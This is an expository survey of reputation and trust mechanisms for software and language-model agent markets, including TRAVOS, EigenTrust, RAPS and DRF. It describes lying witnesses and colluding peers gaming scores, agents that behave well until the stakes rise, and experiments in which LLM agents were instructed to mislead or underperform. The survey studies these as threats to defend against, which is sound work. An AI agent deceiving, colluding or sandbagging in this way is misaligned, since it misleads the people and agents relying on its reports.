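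An average taken over jobs gives busy agents more weight. Suppose ten agents each do 1,000 jobs with a 95% success rate, while 990 others each do one job with a 60% success rate. The success rate across all jobs is 92%, but the average agent's success rate is only 60%. A system that uses 92% as its base rate will greatly overrate newcomers if they resemble the agents that did one job.

Some designs reward volume directly. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension of a blockchain registry for agents, multiplies an agent's average rating by a factor that rises from 0.5 for one piece of feedback to 1 for 1,024 or more. The factor is 0.75 at 32 pieces, so before bonuses and penalties, an agent with 32 perfect ratings ranks below one that averages 80% over 1,024. This gives agents a reason to keep trading under one name, but the score mixes quality with quantity, much as eBay's net count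 did.

Weighting jobs by value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, lets an agent with a few large jobs build up as much evidence as one with many small jobs. But this can overstate how much anyone has learned, because a single success with a weight of 50 gives a Beta score of 0.98, the same as fifty separate successes. Forgetting causes another problem if every job ages the record equally, because ten trivial jobs after a major failure then reduce that failure to 35% of its original weight. A designer can prevent this by multiplying old evidence by λʷ instead of λ, where w is the weight of the new job. Ten jobs with a weight of 0.1 then age the record as much as one job with a weight of 1.

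### When the model behind an agent changes

An update to an agent's model can make most of its record irrelevant. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) proposes that each agent publish its estimated reliability with its system version and an expiry date, for example thirty days later. A change of version would cancel the earlier evidence and require new validation, which could include test tasks with known answers. The proposal is conceptual, and Mittal has not measured its effects in a live network.

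Such a rule works only if somebody notices the change, but a provider can replace a model without telling anyone. Ethereum's *erc 8004*, a standard for agent registries, recommends but does not require a version number for each endpoint (an address where others can reach the agent). Even if that number is correct, it may not identify the model.

Participants in a forum discussion of *ERC-8259*, a draft standard for a registry of agent identities and reputations, considered two ways to treat a declared update. The simpler is to make every new model start from scratch. The other is to link successive versions in a verifiable lineage and let each inherit part of its predecessor's reputation, which amounts to applying a forgetting factor once, at the update. Suppose the old model had 90 successes and 10 failures and the new one fails every time. If the new model inherits the whole record, its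 Beta score falls below 0.5 after 81 failures. If it inherits a fifth of the record, this takes 17 failures, and if it inherits none, it takes one.

Discarding an agent's record after an update protects customers best if the update is bad, but it also penalises good updates. An owner who fixes a serious fault would lose the whole record, and so has a reason to delay the repair or keep quiet about it. Some of the old evidence may also still apply, because the owner's instructions, tools and quality checks can survive a change of model. It therefore seems better by default to carry over part of the record, with less carried over for a completely new model than for a minor revision. An operator could study how much to carry over by comparing agents' results before and after past updates.

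Many agents may run on the same hosted model, so one update can change them all on the same day. Their customers can then learn about the new model faster by pooling results. If ten agents have each done ten jobs since the update, their customers have a hundred observations of the new model, but only ten of how it behaves under any one owner's instructions.

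## How can an agent use what others report?

Agents can pool their evidence about any trustee, not only about a model that has just changed. In a large market they usually have to, since most pairs of agents have met rarely or never. Suppose the importer's buying agent has used a translator once, with a good result. Its Beta score for the translator is 0.67, and with a margin of 0.1 its confidence is only 0.27. Five other customers report 17 good jobs and 3 bad ones between them. Adding these to the buying agent's own record raises the score to 0.83 and the confidence to 0.82.

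*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) gives two conditions for adding reports in this way. The trustee must behave the same way towards everyone, and witnesses must report their experience accurately and truthfully. If both hold, the truster gets the same score and confidence as if it had observed every job itself. This result also assumes that witnesses judge jobs by the truster's standards and that their reports are independent. If one witness repeats what it heard from another, the same job counts twice.

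Both conditions often fail. A translator may take more care over a large customer's work, in which case the customer's honest report overstates the service a small importer can expect. A witness may also praise a business partner or unfairly criticize a competitor. The truster may never learn which of these happened, but it can still notice that a witness's reports are poor predictors.

### TRAVOS step by step

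TRAVOS is a method for using reports when neither condition is certain. Teacy (2006), in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*, gives the example of an agent choosing among three web content suppliers it knows, here called X, Y and Z. The agent has recorded 9 good jobs and 14 bad ones with X, 3 good and none bad with Y, and 18 good and 11 bad with Z, which give Beta scores of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.61.

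The truster asks witnesses only when its own confidence is below the set minimum, because reports about a supplier it already knows well add little accuracy and may mislead it. In the example, the margin is 0.2 and the minimum confidence is 0.95. X and Z meet the minimum, but the confidence for Y is only 0.87, so the truster asks three witnesses about Y. The first, secretly a competitor of Y, reports 15 good jobs and 46 bad ones. The second reports 4 good and 1 bad, and the third reports 3 good and none bad. If the truster simply added up the three reports, Y would score 0.32 and the truster would choose Z.

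Before using the reports, TRAVOS checks how accurate each witness's earlier reports were. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal ranges. The competitor's report implies a score of 0.25, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The truster has dealt with a supplier 15 times after the competitor gave a report in that range, and 11 of those jobs went well. The truster draws the Beta curve for 11 successes and 4 failures and finds the share of its area between 0.2 and 0.4. This share, 0.005, is the estimated accuracy of the competitor's report. The same calculation gives 0.78 and 0.74 for the other two reports.

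The truster then shrinks each report towards ignorance:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ × (reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted spread = 0.289 + ρ × (reported spread − 0.289)

Here ρ is the accuracy, and the spread is the standard deviation of the report's Beta curve. The values 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of the flat curve that represents no information. The truster then converts the adjusted mean and spread back into counts of good and bad jobs.

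| Witness | Reported good, bad | Accuracy | Counted good, bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor of Y | 15, 46 | 0.005 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| Second witness | 4, 1 | 0.78 | 2.52, 0.76 |
| Third witness | 3, 0 | 0.74 | 2.06, 0.18 |

Y's score after the adjustment is 0.74, and the truster chooses Y. Teacy's figures leave out the truster's own three good jobs with Y. Including them gives 0.35 before the adjustment and 0.82 after it, and the truster's choices stay the same.

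Adjusting the spread reduces large reports most. At an accuracy of 0.9, a report of 4 good jobs and 1 bad one counts as about 4 jobs, while a report of 400 good and 100 bad counts as about 85. A witness therefore gains little by inventing a huge record. A witness with no history starts with an accuracy of 0.2, because each range covers a fifth of the flat curve, so its report of the same 500 jobs would count as about 1.5.

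### How well TRAVOS works

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS on 101 simulated suppliers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The truster had no experience of the suppliers and relied on reports from 20 witnesses. The researchers measured error as the average gap between the truster's scores and the true rates. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of about 0.25. They compared TRAVOS with a version of the Beta system that ignores reports far from the majority view.

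Some witnesses lied as much as possible, reporting a score of 0.9 as 0.1. In populations with liars, TRAVOS's error was never higher than the Beta system's. It also fell as the truster learned which witnesses to believe, while the Beta system's error stayed the same. When half the witnesses lied, both methods had errors below the 0.25 benchmark. When all of them lied, both errors rose above 0.25, though TRAVOS's was smaller, and the truster would have done better to ignore every report.

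The Beta system had a small advantage when all the witnesses were honest but imprecise and the truster had dealt with each fewer than ten times. Random errors in such reports tend to cancel out, so a truster that heavily discounts the reports wastes information.

In another experiment, the truster had some experience of its own. When half the witnesses lied and there were only ten past dealings with each, adding their reports temporarily made the truster's estimates worse than those based on its own experience alone. The effect disappeared with twenty dealings per witness.

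Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, found two further weaknesses of TRAVOS by simulating a market with 90 buyers and 6 sellers. When 30% of buyers were dishonest, TRAVOS was much worse than the Beta system's filter at spotting them during the first ten days, because it had little history to judge them by. When sellers behaved well at first and then turned dishonest, its ability to tell honest from dishonest buyers fell almost to chance, presumably because it compared buyers' old, truthful reports with the sellers' new conduct and classed those buyers as dishonest.

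### Discounting by the witness's reputation

Jøsang and Ismail discount a report according to the witness's own reputation. A report of r good jobs and s bad ones supports a belief of r/(r + s + 2) that the trustee is reliable and s/(r + s + 2) that it is not. The remaining 2/(r + s + 2) is uncertainty. If the witness's trustworthiness is T, the truster multiplies both beliefs by T and treats the rest as uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues convert the result back into jobs:

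good jobs counted = 2Tr / ((1 − T)(r + s) + 2)

The formula for bad jobs has s instead of r in the numerator. However many jobs a witness reports, the truster counts at most 2T/(1 − T) of them, which is 18 jobs for a witness with a trustworthiness T of 0.9 and 2 jobs for one with 0.5. The report of 500 jobs that counted as 85 under TRAVOS counts as 17 here.

The rule is simpler than TRAVOS and needs no record of earlier reports if the system already has a reputation for each witness. But that reputation may reflect how well the witness provides its own service rather than how truthfully it reports on others. An excellent translator, for example, can still lie about its competitors.

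### Filtering by majority

A truster that knows nothing about the witnesses can compare their reports with one another. Whitby and colleagues' extension of the Beta system represents each witness's report as a Beta distribution and checks where the trustee's overall score falls on it. If the score is too far into either tail, the system ignores the report and recalculates the overall score.

Filtering out reports that disagree with the overall score works only if a clear majority of witnesses are honest. Suppose ten honest customers each report six good jobs with a seller, while ten liars each report six bad ones. The overall score is 0.5. An honest customer's probability curve has only 0.8% of its area below 0.5, so a filter that cuts off the outer 1% in each tail rejects that customer's report. It rejects the liars' reports for the same reason, which leaves no evidence. In Zhang and colleagues'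 simulations, the filter identified dishonest buyers no better than chance when half of the buyers were dishonest, and much worse than chance when most were. One party may also create a majority by using false identities.

The filter can reject honest reports even when nobody lies about the seller. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a seller has 500 good ratings and no bad ones, for a score of 0.998. A customer who has reported only one to three good jobs has a Beta curve with less than 1% of its area above that score, so the filter treats the customer as dishonest. A better filter would allow for the uncertainty in such short records.

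Zhang and Cohen's method combines the truster's experience of a witness with the witness's agreement with the majority, and relies more on the truster's experience as that experience grows. It did best overall in the comparison, though Zhang and Cohen ran the test themselves and chose the weight that gave their method the best results.

### Correcting reports instead of discarding them

A truster that discounts a consistent liar loses useful evidence. If a witness always reports the opposite of what happened, the truster can reverse its reports. Teacy, Luck and colleagues, in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*, give the milder example of a rater who always awards three stars to suppliers that the truster would give five. Their model, HABIT, learns such relationships by comparing a witness's reports with the truster's own experience.

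*PRep* (Haghpanah and desJardins, 2012) applies the same idea to optimistic and pessimistic witnesses. Suppose a truster has learned that a witness reports 30% of failures as successes. If the witness now reports an 85% success rate, the true rate p satisfies p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.85, so p is about 0.79. In simulated games, PRep identified trustworthy agents faster and more accurately than TRAVOS. However, it assumes a witness distorts its reports about everyone in the same way, so a competitor that lies only about its rivals would mislead it, especially if the truster had judged the competitor's honesty by its reports about other agents.

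### Roles, certificates and social ties

When no useful witness is available, a truster may have to rely on other evidence. REGRET, an early system by Sabater and Sierra, also considers social ties, for instance what other members of the truster's group think of a trustee. It rates conduct from −1 to 1 on several attributes, such as price and quality, and combines the ratings in a weighted average. The weights can depend on whether a rating came from the truster or a witness. Teacy, Luck and colleagues object that REGRET's designers chose these weights by intuition.

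*An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, which combines direct experience and witness reports with roles and certificates. A role is a relationship that suggests how an agent will behave. For example, the importer's agent might expect good service from a translator that belongs to the same company. A certificate is a reference from a past customer that the trustee presents. The truster doesn't have to search for witnesses, but a trustee will show only its best certificates, so they are more useful as evidence that an agent can do a job than as an estimate of how often it fails.

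Statistics can replace some of the guesswork about roles. Teacy describes a model that learns how much the members of a group resemble each other. If most agents from one organisation succeed about 80% of the time, a newcomer from that organisation can start with a score of 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the members' success rates vary widely, membership has little effect on the starting score.

### EigenTrust

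In TRAVOS, each truster finds and judges its own witnesses. EigenTrust instead calculates global scores from everyone's ratings, giving more weight to ratings from agents with high scores. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious participants, or peers, were sending out fake and damaged files.

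Each peer i gives every other peer j a local score sᵢⱼ, the number of satisfactory downloads from j minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. EigenTrust replaces negative scores with 0 and divides by the total:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

Every peer therefore has exactly 1 unit of trust to distribute, and a malicious peer cannot help an accomplice by giving it a score of a million. Suppose three peers have these local scores:

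| Rater | Local scores | Trust given to A | Trust given to B | Trust given to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B: 6, C: 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | A: 5, C: −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | A: 4, B: 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three start with a global score of 1/3. In each round, a peer's new score is the sum of the trust it receives, with each rater's trust multiplied by that rater's current score. A's score after one round is 1/3 × 1 from B plus 1/3 × 0.5 from C, or 0.5. Repeating the calculation gives:

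| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Round 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| Round 2 | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| Round 3 | 0.479 | 0.406 | 0.115 |
| Final | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.118 |

In matrix terms, each round multiplies the list of scores by the transpose of the trust table, and the scores settle at the table's principal left eigenvector. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulation, the scores for a network of 1,000 peers settled in fewer than ten rounds. Each peer's final score is also the share of time someone would spend at that peer if they moved through the network at random, choosing each next peer with a probability equal to the current peer's trust in it.

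Each score is a peer's share of the network's trust, not its success rate, so C's 0.118 doesn't mean that 12% of its files are good. The three peers could have the same scores whether they were all excellent or all mediocre. Normalisation also makes a peer with a bad record look the same as a stranger. B gives C no trust because its downloads from C were bad, but it would also have given C none if they had never met.

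Colluders can exploit the repeated multiplication. Suppose D and E join the network and give all their trust to each other. C has received a few good files from D, so it now gives D a fifth of its trust and splits the rest equally between A and B. Trust flows from C to D in every round, but none flows back from D or E, so they eventually hold all of it.

EigenTrust prevents this by returning a fixed share of trust, a, to a few pre-trusted peers in every round, such as those run by the network's founders:

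new scores = (1 − a) × (trust passed on by all peers) + a × (trust assigned to pre-trusted peers)

If A is the only pre-trusted peer and a is 0.2, D and E have a combined score of only 0.08, while A has 0.49, B 0.33 and C 0.10. Pre-trusted peers also receive the trust of any peer that has no positive ratings to give. The method therefore depends heavily on choosing pre-trusted peers well, and Kamvar and colleagues warn that none of them may belong to a group of colluders.

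In simulations where colluders made up 40% of the peers, about 87% of downloads were fake or damaged when peers chose sources at random. With EigenTrust, about 10% were, which is close to the 5% error rate assumed for honest peers. These results assume that the network calculates the scores correctly. In the proposed design, several peers calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a large enough group of colluders could also falsify the calculation.

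Colluders did more damage when they behaved well some of the time. In a network with 53 good peers and 20 colluders, bad downloads peaked at 28%, when the colluders sent good files half the time. Colluders were more efficient when they divided the work, with some sending only good files and giving all their trust to accomplices that sent only bad ones. About 500 good uploads then produced around 5,000 bad downloads, twice as many as the same effort produced when each colluder mixed good and bad files. This attack works because EigenTrust treats peers that provide good files as honest raters.

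### Merging evidence among language-model agents

RAPS, a system in which language-model agents solve problems together, avoids that assumption by rating an agent's work separately from its honesty as a witness (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*). Each agent keeps three Beta records on every agent it deals with. The first holds its own verdicts on the other agent's work, the second tracks the other agent's credibility as a witness, and the third combines direct and second-hand evidence into an overall reputation. All three give less weight to evidence as it ages.

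When an agent receives a message, a language model checks it for problems such as factual errors and misuse of tools. The agent can also ask a few witnesses for their own records on the sender. It compares each record with its current belief about the sender by dividing the difference between the two averages by their combined uncertainty. A large result counts against the witness. The agent accepts a record that passes this test or comes from a witness it already trusts. It then multiplies the reported evidence by a factor below 1 before adding it, so that second-hand evidence does not overwhelm its own.

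The test offers little protection to an agent that has no evidence yet. The agent's belief is so uncertain that the test result can never exceed about 1.7, so with a limit of 2 it would accept even the most extreme report. An agent with a firm belief may reject honest witnesses who noticed a change before it did. The published update rule also adds a witness's whole record each time the agent consults that witness, so the same job can count repeatedly. Implementers should also check the condition for trusting a witness, which looks like a misprint because it requires a value above a threshold, although high values in these records mean bad conduct.

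Li and colleagues tested RAPS on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with some agents instructed to give misleading arguments.

| Truthful agents | Adversarial agents | Accuracy with reputations | Accuracy without reputations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% |

Reputations made little difference when all the agents were truthful, but raised accuracy by almost 50 percentage points when three of the five were adversarial. The baseline without reputations lacks both direct and second-hand evidence, so the comparison does not measure what the witness reports contributed. Their contribution may well have been small, because five agents that keep exchanging messages can soon judge one another from their own experience. Comparing RAPS with and without witness reports,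 in a large population whose members rarely meet, would better show the reports' value.

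## How do scores decide who interacts with whom?

Once the importer's agent has a score for a translator, it has to decide whether the score is good enough. Suppose the translation is worth 50 to the importer and costs 40, paid in advance. If the translator delivers, the importer gains G = 10. If not, it loses L = 40. With a probability p of delivery, the average result is:

pG − (1 − p)L

The expected profit is positive when p exceeds L/(G + L), which here is 40/50, or 0.8. So the translator whose score rose to 0.83 after five other customers reported on it gets the job, with an expected profit of 1.5.

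The same score is far too low for a safety manual if a mistake would cost the importer 1,000, because the threshold is 1,000/1,010, or 0.99. For a product description that costs 5 and is worth 15, the threshold is 0.33. The rule also assumes that the alternative is to do nothing. If the importer could earn A some other way, p has to exceed (L + A)/(G + L). An alternative worth 5 raises the threshold for the first job from 0.8 to 0.9.

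The rule does not account for confidence in a score. For a single job, two agents with the same Beta score are equally good choices if the score's starting assumption is right. The amount of evidence behind a score matters when the buyer expects to hire again, because the buyer learns more from trying an agent with a short record.

The score must also come from the same kind of work as the job on offer. *AgentReputation* (2026), a design for a decentralised marketplace, gives the example of an agent that has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate and now bids for a security audit. A ranking by overall score would favour this agent, although debugging skill does not imply security expertise. The proposed marketplace would require a record of security audits reviewed by experts.

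### Changing the terms

A buyer that finds a seller's score too low can change the terms instead of refusing the deal. In the table, the seller's deposit goes to the buyer if the job fails, and the check always detects a failure.

| Terms | Gain | Loss | Lowest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 paid in advance | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Price cut to 30 | 20 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Seller puts down a deposit of 20 | 10 | 20 | 0.67 |
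| Half paid in advance, half after a check that costs 2 | 8 | 22 | 0.73 |

If the importer pays in advance, it should pay at most 50p, so a seller with a score of 0.7 can still win the job by charging 35 or less. A good seller loses little by agreeing to deposits and checks. But somebody has to decide whether the job failed, and a buyer that would receive the deposit has a reason to say it did.

### Choosing among several agents

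A fixed threshold treats sellers with scores of 0.81 and 0.99 alike. Choosing the seller with the highest score avoids this but ignores price. The importer can expect a profit of 5 from a seller with a score of 0.9 that charges 40, but 7.5 from one with a score of 0.83 that charges 34.

In AI-Work, the simulated labour market of Chiu and colleagues, the platform weighs both. It ranks bids by:

reputation^0.6 × (price / budget)^−0.4

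An agent with a reputation of 0.7 has to bid about 31% less than one with 0.9 to be equally competitive. When eight language models and two fixed strategies competed for 100 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share, 15.0%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average reputation, 3.36 out of 5, but a share of only 10.9%. A fixed strategy that always sought the best-paid jobs had a reputation of 3.33 and a share of 5.2%. Reputations differed much less than prices did, so low bids could decide many of the contests.

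Another approach is to choose at random but give candidates with higher scores better odds. The usual formula, called softmax, gives each candidate a probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where a higher τ makes the choice more random. A seller with a score of 0.9 is chosen over one with 0.6 about 95% of the time when τ is 0.1, but only 57% of the time when τ is 1. AI-Work gets a similar effect by adding random noise to the scores before ranking them.

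### Learning about the other candidates

A buyer that always hires the agent with the highest score learns nothing more about the others. Suppose one translator delivers 85% of the time and another 95%, but the better one fails its first job and its Beta score drops to 0.33. The other translator succeeds, so its score rises to 0.67 and it gets the next job. Its score will then probably settle near 0.85 and never fall low enough for the buyer to return to the better translator. At the importer's stakes, the buyer loses an average of 5 on every later job as a result.

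Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who must choose among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. One solution, the upper confidence bound or UCB, adds a bonus to the score of any option the buyer has seldom tried:

score + √(2 ln N / n)

N is the number of choices the buyer has made so far, and n is the number of times it chose this agent. After 100 choices, the bonus is 0.96 for an agent chosen 10 times and 0.43 for one chosen 50 times. These are large bonuses for scores that cannot exceed 1, so the formula suits cheap, frequent jobs better than expensive ones.

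In Thompson sampling, the buyer draws a random value from each candidate's Beta curve and hires the candidate with the highest value. A newcomer's curve is flat, so its chance of beating an established seller is exactly 1 minus that seller's score, or 10% against a seller with 0.9. If the newcomer fails its first job, its chance drops to about 1%, provided the established seller has a long record. The newcomer will therefore get a second chance eventually, but buyers won't pay for many failed jobs in the meantime.

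### Newcomers

Many systems start newcomers at 0.5, while AI-Work starts them at the market's recent average. If every buyer applies the importer's threshold of 0.8, an agent that starts at 0.5 never gets work, even though four flawless jobs would raise its Beta score above 0.8. A high starting score solves this but exposes customers to the risk of hiring untested agents. It also encourages agents with bad records to return under new names, which is why some systems deliberately penalise newcomers.

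Trying a newcomer can be a good investment. Suppose half of all newcomers always deliver and half never do, and the importer already has a translator with a score of 0.85. That translator earns it an average of 2.5 per job, while a newcomer's first job loses an average of 15, so the trial costs 17.5 compared with using the translator. If the newcomer delivers, the importer earns 10 on each later job instead of 2.5. Since half of newcomers deliver, the trial gains an average of 3.75 per later job and pays for itself if at least five follow.

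A trial at a tenth of the stakes costs only 1.75, which the first full-sized job recovers. *AgentReputation* takes this approach with the debugging agent, which could start with low-stakes security tasks and build a separate record. But a small job tests skill better than it tests honesty, because an agent that plans to cheat has good reason to behave well until the stakes rise.

If ratings are public, the first customer pays for the trial and everyone else benefits, so each buyer would rather wait for another to go first. A buyer with only one job to offer has no reason to experiment. The newcomer can bear the cost itself by charging 25 or less, or by putting down a deposit of 30. Either makes a score of 0.5 acceptable to the importer. A platform could also send newcomers a small share of jobs and compensate customers for failures.

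Other evidence, such as references from past customers or costly signals, can partly replace a seller's history. *Maintaining vs. milking good reputation when customer feedback is inaccurate* describes an eBay study in which buyers would pay more when sellers gave part of the price to charity, and new sellers in particular could use donations to signal trustworthiness. This works only if a dishonest seller would lose more money by donating than they would gain.

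Cryptographic proofs may offer another kind of evidence for agents that have never dealt with each other. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced its launch in November 2026 with £2.4 million from the British research agency ARIA, is developing such proofs. A supplier's agent could prove that confidential records support its claims about production, emissions or finances without revealing the records. CCTI hypothesises that these proofs will let agents reach agreements they otherwise could not. Even a perfect proof that a supplier can deliver would not show that it will.

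### Assigning tasks to language-model agents

Several recent systems use reputation to divide work among language-model agents. *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a central agent that chooses a team using reputation, cost and an upper confidence bound (UCB) bonus. Agents start with a reputation of 0.5 and score one another's work, and the central agent accepts any agent above 0.9 without further checks. To create differences in ability, the researchers told each copy of DeepSeek-R1 to perform at a low, medium or high level.

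With three agents chosen from a pool of 18, DRF solved 92.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test. DyLAN, an earlier system in which agents also rate each other, solved 88.3%. On logic puzzles, with five agents chosen from 18, DRF got 70.5% right and DyLAN 66.2%. These margins are modest given that some agents in the pool had instructions to give mostly wrong answers. Real agents are unlikely to differ so clearly.

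Two of DRF's formulas are worth checking before reuse. As printed, the selection formula adds an agent's cost instead of subtracting it, which favours expensive agents. The other formula makes the penalty for poor work proportional to the score the work received, so the worst answers reduce an agent's reputation least.

Qi and colleagues add an agent's skill match and reputation, subtract its workload, and use softmax to convert the result into the agent's probability of getting a task. In a simulation with 20 agents and five new tasks per round, the success rate rose from 80.15% in the first round to 94.49% in the fiftieth. We can infer little about reputation from this increase, because success in the simulation depended only on skill match and workload. The agents' final reputations also ranged only from 0.429 to 0.558. Even if reputation had a weight of 1 in the formula, the agent with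 the best reputation would be only 14% more likely to get a task than an otherwise identical agent with the worst.

*DART* multiplies reputation by skill match, so a good reputation does not help an agent get work it lacks the skills for. But its softmax rule also favors better candidates only weakly. The three weights in its formula add up to 1, so the best possible candidate is at most 2.7 times as likely to get a task as the worst. With equal weights and perfect skill matches, raising an agent's reputation from 0.1 to 0.9 makes it only 31% more likely to be selected.

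In five runs of 150 tasks each, adding reputation to skill matching raised *DART*'s average success rate from 89.07% to 90.40%. The standard deviation between runs was about 2 points, so the increase could easily be chance. The full system, which also considers workload, rewards and suspicious behaviour, reached 93.33%. In a separate simulation, three malicious agents out of 22 began corrupting their work at round 30. They received 12.4% of the tasks in the first 50 rounds, close to an equal share of 13.6%, and none after the system quarantined all three. This hard cut-off kept them out, while the gradual preference for agents with better reputations had little visible effect.

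In RAPS, a system by Li and colleagues, agents use reputations to decide where to send their messages. This helped much more when some agents were hostile than when all were honest, so reputation-based selection seems most valuable when there are agents to avoid. It also matters who does the selecting. In Puppeteer, a rival system, a central controller assigns the work, and accuracy fell from 84.3% to 13.7% when that controller was hostile.

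### How selection concentrates work

Choosing partners by score affects later scores, because only agents that get work can add to their records. Frey and van de Rijt (2016), in *Arbitrary Inequality in Reputation Systems*, tested this with people in a laboratory. Participants who were equally trustworthy at the start ended up with very different amounts of business once others could see how they had behaved in past exchanges. Small random differences grew because people preferred partners with a good reputation to those with none.

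Early bad luck can permanently exclude an agent. Suppose buyers hire an agent as long as its Beta score is at least 0.5, the score newcomers start with. The agent gets no more work once its failures outnumber its successes. If it delivers each job with probability p > 1/2, the chance that this ever happens is (1 − p)/p. An agent that delivers 90% of the time has a one-in-nine chance of permanent exclusion, mostly because it has a 10% chance of failing its first job. If buyers ignore the score until the agent has done five jobs, the chance of exclusion falls to about 1%, but an agent that always fails gets five jobs instead of one.

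Software makes concentration worse because an agent can run many copies of itself. A popular human translator eventually has to turn customers away, and they go to someone else. Chiu and colleagues simulated a market of 100 agents with random strategies and found that agents with top reputations took a disproportionate share of the jobs when each agent could do many at once. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and 1 when one agent gets everything. It was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 when agents had a separate reputation for each of 64 types, because they could then specialise.

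Customers gain by concentrating on one translator if it really is better and has spare capacity. Concentration is harmful when the translator's lead is due to luck, or when so many customers depend on it that a single bad update affects them all. Qi and colleagues and *DART* subtract workload from an agent's score, which spreads the work but sends some customers to worse agents.

### Partner choice in networks

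When both sides can choose, cooperators can drop partners that cheat and seek out other cooperators. *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* (2016) models agents that can replace distant partners based on reputation, which helps cooperators form clusters. Agents that searched widely for partners were most common when a moderate amount of reputation information was available. Vilone, Giardini and Paolucci (2014), in *Partner selection supports reputation-based cooperation in a Public Goods Game*, found that cooperation could also spread quickly in large groups that shared the returns from a common fund, if agents could use public scores to choose their partners.

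Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016), in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, tested partner choice with people playing the prisoner's dilemma in groups of 20. In each round, players could drop a neighbour and propose a link to a randomly selected stranger. They saw only each person's score, which was the number of times that person had cooperated in the last five moves. In the version with truthful scores, about 60% of players cooperated at the start and 50% after 30 rounds, and players with higher scores gained new partners more easily.

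Antonioni and colleagues review earlier experiments in which players cooperated less when they had less information about each other's past actions. Cuesta and colleagues used the same payoffs and found that cooperation fell from 50% to 20% when players saw no past actions, but stayed at 50–60% when they saw the last three or five. In an experiment by Gallo and Yan, cooperation was about 30% when players knew only their own neighbours' records and 50–60% when they knew everyone's. The likely reason is that a player can use its neighbours' records to decide whom to leave, but needs strangers' records to decide whom to join.

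Cooperation does not always require reputation. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (Tsvetkova, 2021) reports that more than 95% of moves were cooperative in some experiments where players could treat each partner differently and leave those who cheated. This left little room for reputations to increase cooperation.

Tsvetkova also examined whether reputation makes earnings more unequal, using a simulation and data from nine experiments with people. In the simulation, 100 agents could replace partners that cheated, and reputation let them avoid known cheats when choosing replacements. Reputation widened the earnings gap when many agents always cheated, because those agents ended up isolated. It also made earnings correspond more closely to how cooperative an agent had been. In the experiments where people chose their partners, reputation increased inequality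 in only 10 of 23 comparisons, so it had no consistent effect. Being able to change partners may itself reduce inequality, since Tsvetkova, Wagner and Mao (2018), in *The emergence of inequality in social groups*, found more inequality in fixed networks than in changing ones across 33 experiments.

These results seem to conflict with those of Frey and van de Rijt, but the settings differ. Most players in the network experiments had a similar number of partners, so nobody could attract all the business. Tsvetkova warns that markets of buyers and sellers may behave differently, and a market of software agents with almost unlimited capacity is closer to that case.

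According to *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members*, cooperators find it harder to separate themselves from defectors when players have too few or too many chances to change partners, and one change every three rounds is enough. Software agents can switch after every job, but an agent that leaves a partner after a single failure will abandon many reliable partners that were unlucky, though it will also escape cheats quickly.

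## When does the prospect of a good score make cooperation worthwhile?

A bad score that drives partners away hurts an agent only if the agent expects to need partners again. Game theorists study this with the donation game, in which one agent, the donor, can help another, the recipient. The donor loses c by helping, and the recipient gains b, which is larger than c. Partners change every round, so the recipient can never return the favour or take revenge. If two agents act as donors to each other at the same time, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The earlier example of the buyer and the translator is a game of this kind with b = 2 and c = 1.

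### The cost of one refusal

Suppose every agent gets one chance to help and one chance to be helped in each round, with a different stranger each time. Agents help anyone with a good reputation and refuse anyone with a bad one. An agent that refuses to help a good partner saves c. Another round follows with probability w, the continuation probability, and with probability q the agent's next potential helper knows about the refusal. That helper turns the agent away, which costs it b. If the agent helps somebody in that next round, its reputation recovers, so it loses only one round of help. Helping is therefore worthwhile when:

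w × q × b ≥ c

With b = 2, c = 1 and every refusal known, w has to be at least 0.5, which means an average of at least two rounds. If potential helpers know about only 80% of refusals, w has to be at least 0.625. If they know about fewer than half, helping is never worthwhile, however long the game lasts.

This condition depends on how soon the agent will need help from somebody who can see its record, and the same two agents never have to meet twice. Suppose owners retire 1% of agents each day. An agent that gets a job every day has a continuation probability of 0.99, while one that gets a job every hundred days has a probability of only 0.37. At b = 2 and c = 1, an agent's reputation is worth protecting only if it gets a job at least about every 69 days. Cooperation also fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to help in that round, so a reputation is worthless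 in the round before as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

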